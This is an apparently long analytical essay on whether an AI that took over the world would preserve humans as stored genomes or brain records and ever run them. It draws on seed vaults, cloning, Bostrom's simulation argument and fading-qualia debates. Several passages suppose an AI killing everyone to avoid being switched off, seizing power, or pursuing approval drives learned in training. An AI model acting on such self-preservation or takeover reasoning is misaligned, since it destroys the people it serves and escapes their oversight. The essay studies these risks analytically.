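A small sample would satisfy much of an AI's interest in humans as a species. Each person carries two copies of most genes, so 300 people chosen at random carry 600. The chance that they would all lack a variant found in 1% of copies is 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. At 1.5 gigabytes each, the 300 genomes would take up 450 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. The brains of the same 300 people would show how human memory and language work. Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages would have no speaker in the sample, but recordings and grammars could cover some of them.

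Of these motives, only concern for particular people, whether the AI's own or a buyer's, clearly calls for a full record of everyone. Option value gives some reason for one, because an AI that doesn't know what it will want later can't be sure that a sample will be enough. Such an AI would favour freezing as many brains as possible and putting off the scanning. Curiosity is probably the easiest of these motives to imagine in an AI that has no feeling for humans, but it gives the least reason to record everyone.

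## What do seed banks, frozen zoos and de-extinction show?

People have driven many other species out of their habitats while keeping some of them as seeds, frozen cells or DNA sequences. The history of these collections shows what people tend to store, how often they go back to it, and what else they need when they try to revive something, but no one can infer from it how a misaligned AI would treat records of humans.

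### A seed vault and a war

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, inside a mountain on the Norwegian Arctic island of Spitsbergen, has held spare copies of seeds for genebanks since 2008. Genebanks keep crop varieties for plant breeders. The Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone* (2026) reports that the total passed 1.4 million samples in June 2026. Another 21 genebanks sent more than 16,000 samples in October, and 773 of them came from Ukraine, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022* (2026).

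Only one depositor has ever needed to withdraw seeds from the Svalbard vault on a large scale. The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) had 141,052 samples near Aleppo, Syria, including old varieties of wheat, barley and lentils from the region where farming began. Its staff kept shipping copies to Svalbard after the civil war started, and the vault held 116,476 copies when the last staff had to leave the genebank in 2014. ICARDA withdrew 38,071 in 2015, 54,356 in 2017 and the remaining 24,049 in 2019.

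ICARDA planted the seeds in Lebanon and Morocco. A packet from Svalbard contains too few seeds to share with breeders, so the staff had to grow each variety over several seasons. They caged some plants to stop them from crossing with their neighbours, and put bumblebees inside to pollinate them. In Crop Trust's *An international rescue mission from Syria to Svalbard*, the vault's coordinator said that no sample had gone missing and that all had germinated well. By October 2019 ICARDA had sent 71,229 samples back. NordGen's *Annual Progress Report 2025*, from the Nordic genebank that runs the vault day to day, lists 124,658 ICARDA samples at the end of 2025, more than before the withdrawals.

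The seeds left behind in Syria may be dead. Armed groups occupied the building, and the power often failed. ICARDA still had no information about the collection five years after losing access to it. Staff had sent another 13,939 samples to Turkey in an emergency. About 10,600 samples had no copy in either place, although other genebanks may have had duplicates.

Genebanks have sent 1,494,785 samples to Svalbard. ICARDA has withdrawn just under 8% of them, and NordGen's records list only ten other samples withdrawn for regrowing, three of barley and seven of rye. This low withdrawal rate is a poor guide to how often an AI would use records of humans. Most of the seeds stay in the vault because the originals are still alive somewhere else, and after a takeover there might be no originals.

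ICARDA's case is closer. It succeeded because, after losing its building, ICARDA still had trained staff, fields, donors and the legal right to collect its boxes of seeds.

Storing the seeds also cost less than regrowing them. NordGen spent about €350,000 on the vault in 2025, or roughly 25 cents per sample, excluding building upkeep, while ICARDA's regrowing will go on until at least 2030. Ola Westengen, a Norwegian researcher, said in Mongabay's *Through war, wildfire and pandemic, the world's seed vaults hold strong* (2020) that somebody has to keep growing fresh seed to replace the old, and complained that people imagine a time capsule instead. In 2019, only 11 years after the vault opened, engineers had to waterproof its entrance because the permafrost around it was melting.

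### Cells that waited for a use

The Frozen Zoo in San Diego started freezing animal cells in 1975, two decades before anyone cloned a mammal from an adult cell. It now holds living cells from more than 11,500 animals of 1,337 species, in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C. Its owner, the San Diego Zoo Wildlife Alliance (2025), says the collecting began long before scientists knew how they might use the cells. This is an example of keeping something for its option value, meaning its possible later use, much as Turchin recommends that an AI do.

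To clone an animal from such cells, scientists take an egg from a related female, remove its nucleus, fuse it with a thawed cell and place the resulting embryo in a surrogate mother. In *Endangered Przewalski's Horse, Equus przewalskii, Cloned from Historically Cryopreserved Cells* (2025), Novak, Ryder and colleagues describe doing this with cells that the zoo had frozen in 1980. The donor was Kuporovitch, a stallion who lived from 1975 to 1998. The researchers made 11 embryos with eggs from domestic horses and put one into each of 11 domestic mares. Seven became pregnant, and two gave birth to healthy foals, Kurt and Ollie.

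Przewalski's horse already had a living population, all descended from 12 animals caught in the wild. The clones were meant to restore genetic variety that breeders had nearly lost, largely through their own choices. The stallion Kuporovitch had some domestic ancestry, which the breeding programme tried for decades to remove. He bred in only 4 of 21 possible seasons, and just 61 of the 8,316 foals born between 1978 and 2023 descended from him. The managers abandoned this policy completely in 2004, and his line then became one of the most valuable in the frozen collection. What survives in a collection depends on what its keepers consider authentic at the time, but in this case the stored tissue allowed them to reverse their earlier decision.

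The black-footed ferret, a North American predator, has the same problem of too few ancestors, since all those alive before cloning descended from seven animals. The Frozen Zoo had kept cells from Willa, a ferret from the 1980s. ABC News' *Cloning makes three* reports that she had about three times as many unique genetic variants as biologists now find in the species. Her first clone, Elizabeth Ann, was born in 2020 but could not breed because of a defect unrelated to cloning. Two more, Noreen and Antonia, were born in 2023. Antonia had three kits in 2024, one of which died just after birth, and The Colorado Sun reported that there were no plans to release the surviving two. In the summer of 2025, the clones and their descendants produced 12 more kits, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *A New Generation Begins*. Elizabeth Ann and Noreen have since died.

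Successes like these are still rare. Novak and Ryder's team counts the horse as only the fifth endangered species to be cloned. Even if all five had come from San Diego, they would make up less than 0.4% of the species in the Frozen Zoo, though researchers also use the cells for other purposes, such as sequencing genomes. *Towards Practical Conservation Cloning* (Novak, Brand and colleagues, 2025) describes most earlier work on cloning wild animals as one-off studies and argues that the horse and the ferret should change the widespread view that cloning is no use for conservation. Several of its authors work for Revive & Restore, which helped produce both sets of clones.

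### The last rhinos and the last ibex

Only two northern white rhinos are left, a mother and daughter called Najin and Fatu, who live under guard in Kenya. The last male died in 2018, and neither female can carry a calf. An international project called BioRescue has therefore collected eggs from Fatu, fertilised them with stored sperm from dead males, and frozen the embryos. The project had about 30 embryos by early 2024.

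The team plans to use southern white rhinos, close relatives of the northern white, as surrogates. In 2023 it practised with a southern white embryo and achieved the first rhino pregnancy from an embryo transfer. The surrogate died of a bacterial infection about 70 days into the pregnancy, carrying an apparently healthy fetus 6.4 centimetres long. The team has since transferred northern white embryos, but as of autumn 2025 none had led to a birth. Other researchers have turned northern white rhino cells into stem cells and then into precursors of eggs and sperm. If they could make working eggs, the project would no longer depend on one ageing female for them.

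The stored cells of the Pyrenean ibex, a wild goat also called the bucardo, all came from Celia, the last one alive. Spanish scientists took skin samples from her in 1999, and a falling tree killed her the following January. José Folch and colleagues later fused her cells with eggs from domestic goats. They transferred 208 embryos to 57 females. Seven became pregnant, and one carried a kid to term. The team delivered it by caesarean section in July 2003, but it died within minutes because its lungs were malformed. It was the first animal anyone had brought back from an extinct subspecies. Even a healthy clone would not have saved the bucardo, because every clone of Celia would have been female and no males were left.

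### Wolves with twenty edits

In April 2025 the Texas company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, a large American predator that died out more than 10,000 years ago. Nobody had frozen any dire wolf cells, so the company's scientists read DNA from a 13,000-year-old tooth and a 72,000-year-old skull. They edited the cells of a grey wolf to match that DNA in a few places, then cloned the edited cells, using domestic dogs as surrogates. The three pups had pale coats and grew larger than most grey wolves.

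The scientists made 20 edits in 14 genes, and 15 of the edits copied variants found in dire wolves. Colossal says gray wolf and dire wolf genomes are 99.5% identical. A 0.5% difference in a genome of about 2.4 billion letters is about 12 million letters, so those 15 edits covered roughly one difference in 800,000. Many of the differences probably do nothing, but nobody knows which ones shaped the dire wolf's behavior.

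Wild dog specialists at the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) replied that the pups were neither dire wolves nor proxies for them. The IUCN uses "proxy" to mean a stand-in that fills an extinct species' role in nature, and these animals live in a fenced reserve. Colossal's chief scientist, Beth Shapiro, agreed in an interview that they are grey wolves with 20 edits. The company has also argued that biologists define species in several ways, and that under one definition an animal that looks enough like a dire wolf can count as one.

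An AI working from damaged brain records could similarly fill the gaps with whatever is typical of human brains and give the result the dead person's name. Critics of the wolves can compare them with a published genome, but the damaged record might be the only evidence of what the original person was like.

### What the freezer leaves out

Every one of these attempts needed help from living animals.

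| Animal | What people had kept | Whose eggs | Surrogate mothers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Przewalski's horse | Cells frozen in 1980 | Domestic horses | Domestic horses |
| Black-footed ferret | Cells from the 1980s | Domestic ferrets | Domestic ferrets |
| Northern white rhino | Sperm and embryos | Fatu, one of the last two | Southern white rhinos |
| Pyrenean ibex | Skin cells from one female | Domestic goats | Spanish ibex and ibex–goat hybrids |
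| "Dire wolf" | Nothing but ancient bones and teeth | Domestic dogs | Domestic dogs |

A clone also gets nearly all of its mitochondrial DNA, the small amount of separate DNA in the structures that supply a cell with energy, from the egg. Kurt is therefore a copy of Kuporovitch with a domestic horse's mitochondria. Humans have no living relative that close. Chimpanzees and bonobos are the nearest, and they differ from us much more than a domestic horse differs from a wild one. An AI that had kept only human cells or genomes would therefore need living women to bring people back, or it would have to invent artificial eggs and wombs. An AI that can scan a brain could probably invent artificial eggs and wombs, but it would have to care enough to do the work.

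A species can also lose what its members learned from one another. Kurt grew up with a domestic mare, so his keepers later gave him a young Przewalski's horse as a companion who could teach him how his own kind behave. For the same reason, BioRescue has wanted a calf to be born while Najin and Fatu are alive. From 2001 to 2015, conservationists used ultralight aircraft to teach captive-raised whooping cranes to migrate from Wisconsin to Florida. The cranes learned the route but were poor at raising chicks. Children raised by an AI from stored human embryos would have a harder time, since they could learn only from the AI and its recordings.

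A good brain record would avoid this loss, but none of the projects described here has tried to preserve an animal's memories. The closest is a project that Species360, which runs a database for zoos, announced in 2026 in partnership with the Frozen Zoo. It will link the frozen cells to the animals' health and care records, so a future user might at least know something about the life of the animal the cells came from.

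People have also stored human genomes and embryos. In 2024 a team at the University of Southampton used a laser to write a full human genome as tiny structures inside a disc of fused quartz, which they expect to last for billions of years. The disc is kept in an archive in an Austrian salt mine and is etched with pictures showing what the data are. The format can hold up to 360 terabytes, which is enough for 240,000 genomes but only about a third of a one-petabyte brain record. The team acknowledged that nobody can yet make a human from the data alone. Frozen embryos are much more useful for producing a living person. In July 2025 a woman in Ohio gave birth to a boy from an embryo that a clinic had frozen in 1994. But frozen embryos last only as long as someone keeps refilling the liquid nitrogen.

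### Does a backup make people careless?

Insurers use the term "moral hazard" for the tendency to take more risks when a loss is covered. Conservationists worry that seed banks and cloning will have this effect, and that governments will let a species die out because its cells are in a freezer.

Some politicians have made roughly that argument. Soon after Colossal announced its wolf pups, Doug Burgum, the US Interior Secretary, welcomed de-extinction as a possible foundation for conservation and praised innovation over regulation. He also told his staff that people upset about losing a species now had a chance to bring it back. In the same month, his department proposed to stop treating habitat destruction as harm to endangered species. The administration had wanted looser rules well before it heard about the pups, so they probably only gave it a new argument.

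Grand Coulee Dam, finished in 1942, cut salmon off from the upper Columbia River, and the US government built hatcheries to make up for the loss. Historians of the river have argued that faith in hatcheries made it easier to approve one dam after another. Hatcheries breed fish instead of storing them, but like frozen zoos, they seemed to offer a way to keep an animal after destroying its habitat.

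Reviving extinct species could also harm living ones by diverting money from their conservation. In 2017 Joseph Bennett and colleagues estimated the cost of conserving revived species in New Zealand and New South Wales. They estimated that if the New Zealand government paid to conserve 11 revived species, it would have to give up conserving about 31 species that still exist. Private sponsors could cover the cost instead, but they would usually save more species by spending the same money on living ones.

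Ordinary people seem harder to sway. Christopher Lean and colleagues gave volunteers stories in which a project would wipe out a species, and found no evidence that a promise to bring it back later made the extinction more acceptable. But the volunteers had nothing at stake when they answered, and the people who decide on dams have more to gain from believing the promise.

Organisations that store seeds or animal cells present storage as an addition to protection. The San Diego Zoo Wildlife Alliance calls nature the most powerful biodiversity bank, and the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service says that cloning is no replacement for restoring habitats and returning ferrets to the wild. Press releases would be likely to say this anyway, but both organisations also run breeding and reintroduction programmes. Neglect also seems to affect both kinds of conservation. *Status and future of seed conservation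 of threatened plants* (Ensslin, White and colleagues, 2026) found that the 44 countries it covered had generally missed their targets for banking the seeds of threatened plants. If governments were using seed banks as an excuse to neglect wild plants, one might expect them to have met these targets.

Overall, this is weak evidence that storage changes what most people want, and somewhat better evidence that it helps those who already want to go ahead. The second effect could matter for an AI that is slightly reluctant to kill people. Turchin asks such an AI to store humanity if it must destroy humanity. That request is sensible if the AI has already decided, but an undecided AI might read it as permission, particularly if it overestimated the quality of its scans.

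### Kinds, individuals and keepers

The seeds that ICARDA returned to Svalbard were the offspring of those it had taken out and planted. Offspring were enough because the purpose was to keep a variety of barley, not particular grains. Kurt's keepers likewise wanted Kuporovitch's genes in the herd. They weren't trying to extend the dead stallion's life, and nobody thinks Kurt's birth did so. No collection of this kind has ever brought anyone back by the standard most people would apply to their own survival, and its keepers would not consider that a failure.

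This makes the record of seed banks and zoos more relevant if the AI wants to keep humanity as a species. Such an AI could copy the Frozen Zoo almost exactly by freezing cells from a few hundred donors. The record offers little reassurance to someone hoping that the AI will preserve them personally.

The successful cases also depended on a surviving population. The horses and ferrets joined living herds and colonies, and ICARDA's seeds went back to farmers and breeders who were waiting for them. When the stored material was nearly all that remained, as with the ibex, the attempt failed. That failure was partly due to bad luck and the technology of 2003, and an AI able to take over the world should be much better at biology. But without a living population, it would still have to supply everything that such a population normally provides.

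The biggest difference between these collections and an AI's store of human data is the keepers' motives. The people who run seed banks and frozen zoos value the species in them, and often spend their careers trying to return them to the wild. They are seldom the people who destroyed the species' habitat. In a takeover, the same AI would remove the humans and decide whether to revive them. Its reasons for removing them might still apply when the time came to revive them, and no separate group of conservationists would be there to argue with it.

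## Would the stored humans ever be run?

An AI could keep brain records forever and never run them. Most seeds in the Svalbard vault have never left it, and the AI in AI 2027 has done nothing with its brain scans by the end of the story.

Some reasons for keeping records even suggest that the AI will leave them unused. In the earlier example of option value, the AI would make records even if its chance of ever using them was only just above one in a million, much as people insure their houses against fires they don't expect.

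An AI would run the records only if it had a purpose that the data alone couldn't serve. Writers have suggested several such purposes, which differ greatly in how many people the AI would run, how accurately, for how long and in what surroundings.

### Replaying history

In an online debate about whether a superintelligence would still need humans, one participant argued that a broad range of superintelligences would preserve their history and run simulations of it. The participant didn't claim this of every superintelligence, or even of 99% of the likely ones. But like Turchin, this person thought that even an AI that wanted only to make gold atoms would find clues in its own origins about any aliens it might meet, and that the subject could keep an AI busy for billions of years.

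An AI would need simulations to find out how likely its own development was, as Turchin suggests, because history happened only once. It would have to run many simulations from similar conditions and count the results. If about half the runs ended in a takeover, 100 runs would give the true frequency to within about 10 percentage points, and 10,000 runs to within about one.

This is a reason to run a great many human minds, but not necessarily the stored ones. Brain records made at the takeover show people as they were then. To replay the previous 30 years, the AI would have to work out what they were like at the start, and it would have no records of most people who had died during that time. It would be easier to invent a population with a realistic mix of abilities and temperaments, which would work just as well for counting outcomes. The AI might use the real records only to make the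 invented people more convincing.

Others doubted that the research would take long or need humans at all. One said a single generation should provide more than enough data. Another argued that if AIs tend to replace the species that build them, other AIs are a better guide to aliens than humans are, and come in more varieties. An AI could also study animals, design new creatures to test particular theories, or bring up a few real humans. A participant who accepted the basic argument still expected the research to use only a tiny share of the AI's resources, since each new study would reveal less than the last. The same person noted that the research wouldn't guarantee the simulated people long or pleasant lives, since a faithful copy of history would include the famines.

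Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that stored humans would be run. In *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI looking for interesting minds could almost always design better ones than ours. They can't rule out that an AI would occasionally run emulations of humans in a controlled setting, but they call such scenarios exotic and mostly unhappy.

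### What Bostrom's argument leaves open

An ancestor simulation, as *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* defines it, covers the entire mental history of humankind. Bostrom allows for 100 billion people living 50 years each, with brains that perform 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. That comes to

10¹¹ × 50 × (3 × 10⁷) × (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷) ≈ 10³⁴ to 10³⁷ operations,

about ten times the range he gives, though it makes no difference to his argument. The planet-sized computer he describes could get through it in about 15 millionths of a second.

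Bostrom argues that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations at our level fail to reach a "posthuman" stage, with technology near the physical limits; almost none that reach it are interested in running ancestor simulations; or almost everyone with experiences like ours is living in a simulation. His argument doesn't show that any sufficiently powerful AI would eventually run ancestor simulations.

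The reasoning depends on a simple ratio. Let *f*ₚ be the fraction of civilisations that become posthuman, *f*ᵢ the fraction of those that are interested in ancestor simulations, and *N* the average number that an interested civilisation runs. The fraction of people who are simulated is then

*f*ₚ*f*ᵢ*N* ÷ (*f*ₚ*f*ᵢ*N* + 1).

If one civilisation in a thousand became posthuman, one in a thousand of those were interested in running simulations, and each of these ran a billion, simulated people would still outnumber real ones by a thousand to one. Because each interested civilisation could run an enormous number of simulations, nearly all people would be simulated unless the fraction of civilisations that become posthuman, or the fraction of those that are interested, is extremely small.

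But *f*ᵢ, the fraction of advanced civilisations interested in simulating their ancestors, might be extremely small, and someone predicting an AI's behaviour needs to know whether it is. Bostrom (2025) writes in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that there is no very strong evidence for or against any of the three possibilities, and that many of the people who find the answer obvious are overconfident. In his original paper, he suggests several reasons why advanced civilisations might not run such simulations. They might be so intelligent that they would learn almost nothing from them. For entertainment, they could get more pleasure by stimulating their own reward centres directly. They might also consider the simulations immoral and ban them.

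Bostrom thinks *f*ᵢ, the fraction of advanced civilisations interested in running ancestor simulations, would be very small only if civilisations strongly converged, because a single rich hobbyist could run one even if no one else were interested. This argument is weaker after an AI takeover if one AI controls everything, since whether anyone runs the simulations then depends on that AI's goals. If several independent AIs hold power, it is again plausible that one of them would run a simulation even if the others had no interest.

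### Running as little as possible

An AI would probably not run all the stored humans to answer a question about humans. The 2003 paper describes simulations in which only one person or a small group is fully simulated, while everyone else is a "shadow-person" with just enough detail to seem real. The simulators could also skip parts of people's lives and give them false memories of the missing time. In the FAQ, Bostrom adds that shadow-people might exist only while a fully simulated person was interacting with them. Software could fill in the scenery when someone looked at it, as computer games do. If anybody noticed a mistake, the simulators could edit that person's brain or restart from a saved point.

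Bostrom uses these shortcuts to answer the astrophysicist Franco Vazza, who argued in 2025 that simulating our universe is nearly impossible. Simulators only have to convince the people inside, so they don't have to model every atom. With the same shortcuts, an AI that has stored someone's brain could simulate a convincing version of humanity without running that person.

Many experiments would need even less. A researcher studying how people take bad news could run one person for an hour, reset the emulation, change the wording and repeat a thousand times. The runs would add up to about 42 days of experience, but the person would remember nothing from one to the next. On the improved chips described earlier, at the least detailed level that Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop favoured, the experiment would use about one kilowatt-hour.

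The subjects probably wouldn't know they were in a simulation. The philosopher Preston Greene has argued that a simulation meant to show how real civilisations develop would lose its value if its inhabitants found out they were in one, and that the simulators might then shut it down. Bostrom expects simulators to stop simulated civilisations from using too much computing power, possibly by ending the simulation. He notes that they could end a simulation without ending the individuals in it, but a researcher who had finished with those individuals would have no particular reason to keep them running.

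The AI might be able to answer its question without running anyone. Forecasters predict storms without tracking every raindrop, and language models can already predict many of a person's survey answers from a two-hour interview. An AI that had examined thousands of brains could presumably predict much more. Emulations would be most useful for situations no human had ever been in, such as a first meeting with an alien AI, because there would be no past behaviour to learn from.

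A very detailed prediction might amount to running a mind. *Distant SIs*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, warns that an AI modelling distant civilisations could commit "mindcrime" by creating thinking beings inside its own calculations and harming them. An AI could do this to human-like minds without accessing any stored brain records.

### Customers and jobs

If the AI kept records to sell them, the buyer would decide whether to run them. The If Anyone Builds It supplement describes distant aliens who buy a copy of the record of Earth and run digital humans for their own purposes in something like a zoo. It calls this the most plausible story its authors know in which humanity goes on living after an AI takeover.

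The AI selling the records might run a few people briefly to prove that the records work. A museum might then want to run one village on a loop, while aliens upset about humanity's death might want to bring everyone back in good conditions. Since the AI could sell the same data to several buyers, the same people might be run in both ways.

The stored humans could wait a long time. AI 2027 mentions theoretical reasons to expect no aliens for 50 million light years beyond the edge of our galaxy. If that is right, the AI and the aliens wouldn't meet for about 25 million years, even if they travelled towards each other at almost the speed of light. The distance would also make it less urgent to study humans for clues about aliens.

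Turchin suggests that an AI could use emulated humans as components of its own mind or as the brains of its robots. It would then have little reason to run everyone, because it could make a million copies of one good engineer. But an AI would most need human minds early on, when its own software still had gaps and it couldn't yet scan a brain. By the time it could scan one, it could probably write software that did the work better than the engineer.

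### An audience that always approves

Developers train AIs partly by rewarding answers that people like. This might give an AI a lasting drive to get human approval, or something that resembles it. Such a drive seems at first to be a good reason to keep people running, since a brain that is only stored can't approve of anything.

Real people, however, would not approve constantly. They sleep, get bored and change the subject, and after a takeover they would have many reasons to object. Suppose a person is awake for two-thirds of the day and approves of half of what the AI shows them. A redesigned person who never slept and liked everything would provide three times as much approval for the same amount of computing. The AI could then reduce the computing further by removing anything that approval didn't require, such as childhood memories or an interest in football.

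In AI 2027, for example, the AI behind the takeover has scans of real humans in storage but breeds office creatures instead. The creatures satisfy some of its drives, which come from a messy set of goals built mainly around doing impressive research and gaining knowledge and power.

Soares goes further in a parable from 2023, which he and Yudkowsky reprint in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*. An AI fills galaxy after galaxy with "puppet shows", in which vaguely human-shaped figures perform strange, exaggerated dances. The shows satisfy abstract drives the AI picked up in training. The result is complicated, since no two puppets say the same thing, but nobody is watching. The AI had itself taken apart long ago to make room for more shows.

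Both stories are invented, and nobody knows whether training would give an AI drives like these. But they show why a drive that originally involved humans might not lead an AI to run any of the stored ones. That would depend largely on exactly what the AI wanted. If it cared about approval from its own developers, it might run a few hundred of them, perhaps after editing their opinions. If it were satisfied by anything that smiled, it wouldn't need the records.

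### Bringing people back for their own sake

An AI that cared about the people it had recorded would have a reason to run them that no model or substitute could satisfy. It would also have a reason to run them together, since a woman who woke up without her children would miss them, and the children would need friends and teachers. Caring about one person would therefore give the AI a reason to run the people around them, and eventually a whole society.

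A slightly kind AI might still have killed everyone early on, because it was afraid they would switch it off, and made records of them because it regretted having to kill them. Years later, it could run them inside a computer it controlled, where they would be no threat to it. Someone who died in a takeover could reasonably hope for an AI like this.

The restored society would still be missing people whom the robots had reached too late to record well. The AI could leave them out, or it could give a widow an imitation of her husband without telling her. An AI that cared only slightly about humans, and just wanted them to exist in some form, might run much less than a whole society. It could run a small town, or run everyone for a weekend each century.

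### Would it be worth waiting?

An AI might have a good reason to run people and still delay. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) argue in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that an advanced civilisation should gather its resources and then sleep for most of the universe's history. They call this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer, and offer it as an explanation for why we see no aliens.

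Like Ord's estimate of how much more computing a colder universe would allow, their argument depends on the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information,

*E* = *kT* ln 2,

where *T* is the temperature of whatever absorbs the waste heat and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Computers can in principle avoid most erasures by working reversibly, but they still have to correct errors, and that means erasing some bits. The coldest thing widely available to absorb the heat is the background radiation that fills space, now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero. As the universe expands, this will fall to about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees, a minimum it will reach in 1.4 trillion years. The same energy would then pay for 10³⁰ times as many erasures.

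A mind that was switched off would not experience the wait, and Sandberg and colleagues think an advanced civilisation would already have seen most of what there is to see in the present universe. The wait has to end because the universe eventually stops cooling and slow natural processes damage the stored data and machinery.

*Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) argues in reply that this overlooks other places to put the disorder a computer produces. The universe is full of things at different temperatures. An engine running between a hot object and a cold one can power the erasure of errors and push the disorder into the cold object until the two are equally warm. The computer uses up order, not energy. One bit of order erases one bit of error at any temperature, so saving the order for a colder era gains nothing.

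Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilisation gains by waiting only after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up all the temperature differences within it. They admit that their model is simple and may leave out important features of a real expanding universe. Still, their objection seems to defeat the main argument for a trillion-year wait, and it applies equally to Ord's estimate.

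Shorter waits are easier to defend. If an AI's computing capacity doubled every year, it would have a million times as much after 20 years. Meanwhile, it could repair damaged records and test its emulation methods on mice. A caring AI might wait decades to avoid waking people in a faulty emulation, and an AI with a scientific question might wait until the experiment needed very little of its computing capacity. But once everyone could run on a tiny fraction of its computers, the AI would gain very little by waiting longer.

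### Reasons never to do it

A delay in running the stored humans could become permanent, because the archive might be lost first. If an archive has a one in a million chance of being lost each year, it has a 37% chance of lasting a million years and almost no chance of lasting a billion. For it to have a 90% chance of lasting a billion years, the annual risk would have to be about one in 10 billion. Keeping copies around several stars and repairing them regularly would help, if the AI still cared enough to do it.

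The AI could also keep the data but lose the ability to use it. A compact brain record is useless without the shared library of general facts about neurons, and if the AI lost that library, it might have no living brains left to study to rebuild it. The AI's goals could also change, or it could hand over to a successor that had never met a human and saw deleting the archive as a good way to save space.

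The AI may never have a reason to run the stored humans. It might learn what it wants to know from models that need less computing power, or from a few early experiments. It might also reserve all its computing power for its main goal, even if the runs would need very little.

The best argument that the stored humans would be run is also that running them would take few resources. Making the records is the difficult part, and once they exist, an AI willing to give up even a trillionth of its resources could run a lot of people. An AI that had scanned everyone for their own sake would very likely run them, while one that had scanned them as a precaution would still need something to prompt it.

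### Who would wake up?

The table gives a plausible run for each motive, assuming that the AI does no more than it needs to.

| Reason to run people | How many | How accurate | How long | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on how AIs arise | A few thousand in full, many times over | Realistic, but not necessarily real people | Decades per run | A copy of the past |
| Predicting evolved minds | Dozens or hundreds | Accurate about humans in general | Minutes to years | Whatever the experiment requires |
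| Selling to aliens | A few as a demonstration, then the buyer's choice | As accurate as the buyer can check | The buyer's choice | The buyer's choice |
| Work | A few talented people, copied many times | Accurate skills, with memories optional | Until the job is done | A workplace |
| Approval | As many as possible | Just human enough to count | Indefinitely | Designed to please them |
| Concern for the people recorded | Everyone | As close to the originals as possible | As long as they want | A society they would choose |

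Only concern for the people themselves, whether the AI's or a buyer's, clearly leads to restoring a full society. The other motives more easily explain running simulations briefly, including only a few people, or altering them, and several could be satisfied by simulating humans who never existed.

An AI that ran only some of the stored people would probably not pick them at random. Bostrom suspects that simulators would be most interested in unusually important people, and an AI researching its own origins would presumably start with the engineers who built it. If it ran 1,000 people from an archive of 8 billion a million times each, that would be a billion runs, or one for every eight people stored. But someone picked at random from the archive would have only a 1 in 8 million chance of being among the thousand.

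## Would a simulated human be conscious?

An emulation could talk, complain and recognise its children without feeling anything. If it felt nothing, running the records would bring nobody back, whatever makes someone the same person over time. This section uses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's definition, under which a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. A bat is probably conscious in this sense, and a stone probably is not.

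Whether a conscious emulation would also be the person who died is a separate question.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Functionalists think that a mind depends on how its parts interact, not on what they are made of. People who hope that emulations would be conscious usually assume computational functionalism, the stronger view that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness.

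The philosopher David Chalmers gave the best-known argument that the material doesn't matter. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) argues that any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious brain has the same "qualia", the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. A description of a system's functional organisation lists its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside signals. The description must be at a "fine enough grain" to settle how the system would behave. Chalmers thinks a description of every neuron would probably do.

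The argument starts from the opposite assumption and tries to show that it leads somewhere absurd:

1. Suppose that a silicon copy of someone's brain, with the same functional organisation, has no experience.
2. Replace one neuron in the living brain with a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did. Then replace a second, and carry on until only chips are left. The person's behaviour never changes.
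3. The person was conscious at the start and is not at the end, so experience must either vanish suddenly or fade.
4. If it vanishes suddenly, one neuron makes the difference between vivid experience and none. Chalmers knows of no other law of nature with a break like that, and any particular neuron would be an arbitrary place for it.
5. If it fades, there is someone halfway along, whom Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game Joe sees the players' bright red shirts as a dull pink. He says they are bright red, and believes it.
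6. Joe is conscious and reasons perfectly well, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds this very implausible, so he rejects the assumption in step 1.

Chalmers has a second argument, against the idea that a silicon brain would be conscious but see different colours. Surgeons install a silicon copy of one of your brain circuits as a backup, with a switch between the two. If the chips produce blue where the neurons produce red, flipping the switch back and forth makes a red apple look blue, then red again. You notice nothing, even while staring at the apple, because your functional organisation stays the same. Chalmers used to consider this the stronger argument, but he now prefers the one about Joe, according to *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025).

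The philosopher John Searle imagined a patient going blind as chips replace his neurons. The patient wants to shout that he can't see, but hears his own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers replies that the patient's panic would have to exist somewhere. But the remaining neurons are doing just what they did before, and nobody thinks the chips have thoughts of their own.

### The premise that critics deny

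The argument depends on step 6, the claim that a rational, conscious being can't be so badly wrong about its own experience. The philosopher Ned Block objects that Joe is impaired, because he can no longer accurately examine his own experience. Anyone who calls Joe healthy because his functional organisation hasn't changed is assuming that functional organisation is all that matters. Some real people are also blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's isn't, but this depends on what counts as an impairment, which is already in dispute.

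Mogensen rejects the choice in step 3. Suppose that consciousness is a pattern of activity across a whole brain, and that the same pattern in something other than a brain would not be conscious. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear whether the thing in the skull is still a brain. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace with gold, a speck at a time. At some point nobody can say whether it is still a bronze statue, but it never becomes a bronze statue of someone else. Similarly, Joe never sees dull pink, but it becomes indefinite whether he has the original experience or none at all.

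To make this reply, Mogensen has to deny that Joe would lose his sight but keep his hearing if the surgeons replaced all the visual neurons first. One might expect that result, but a Joe who had lost only his sight would again be badly wrong about his own experience. Mogensen also has to accept that there may be no fact about whether someone is conscious, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to believe.

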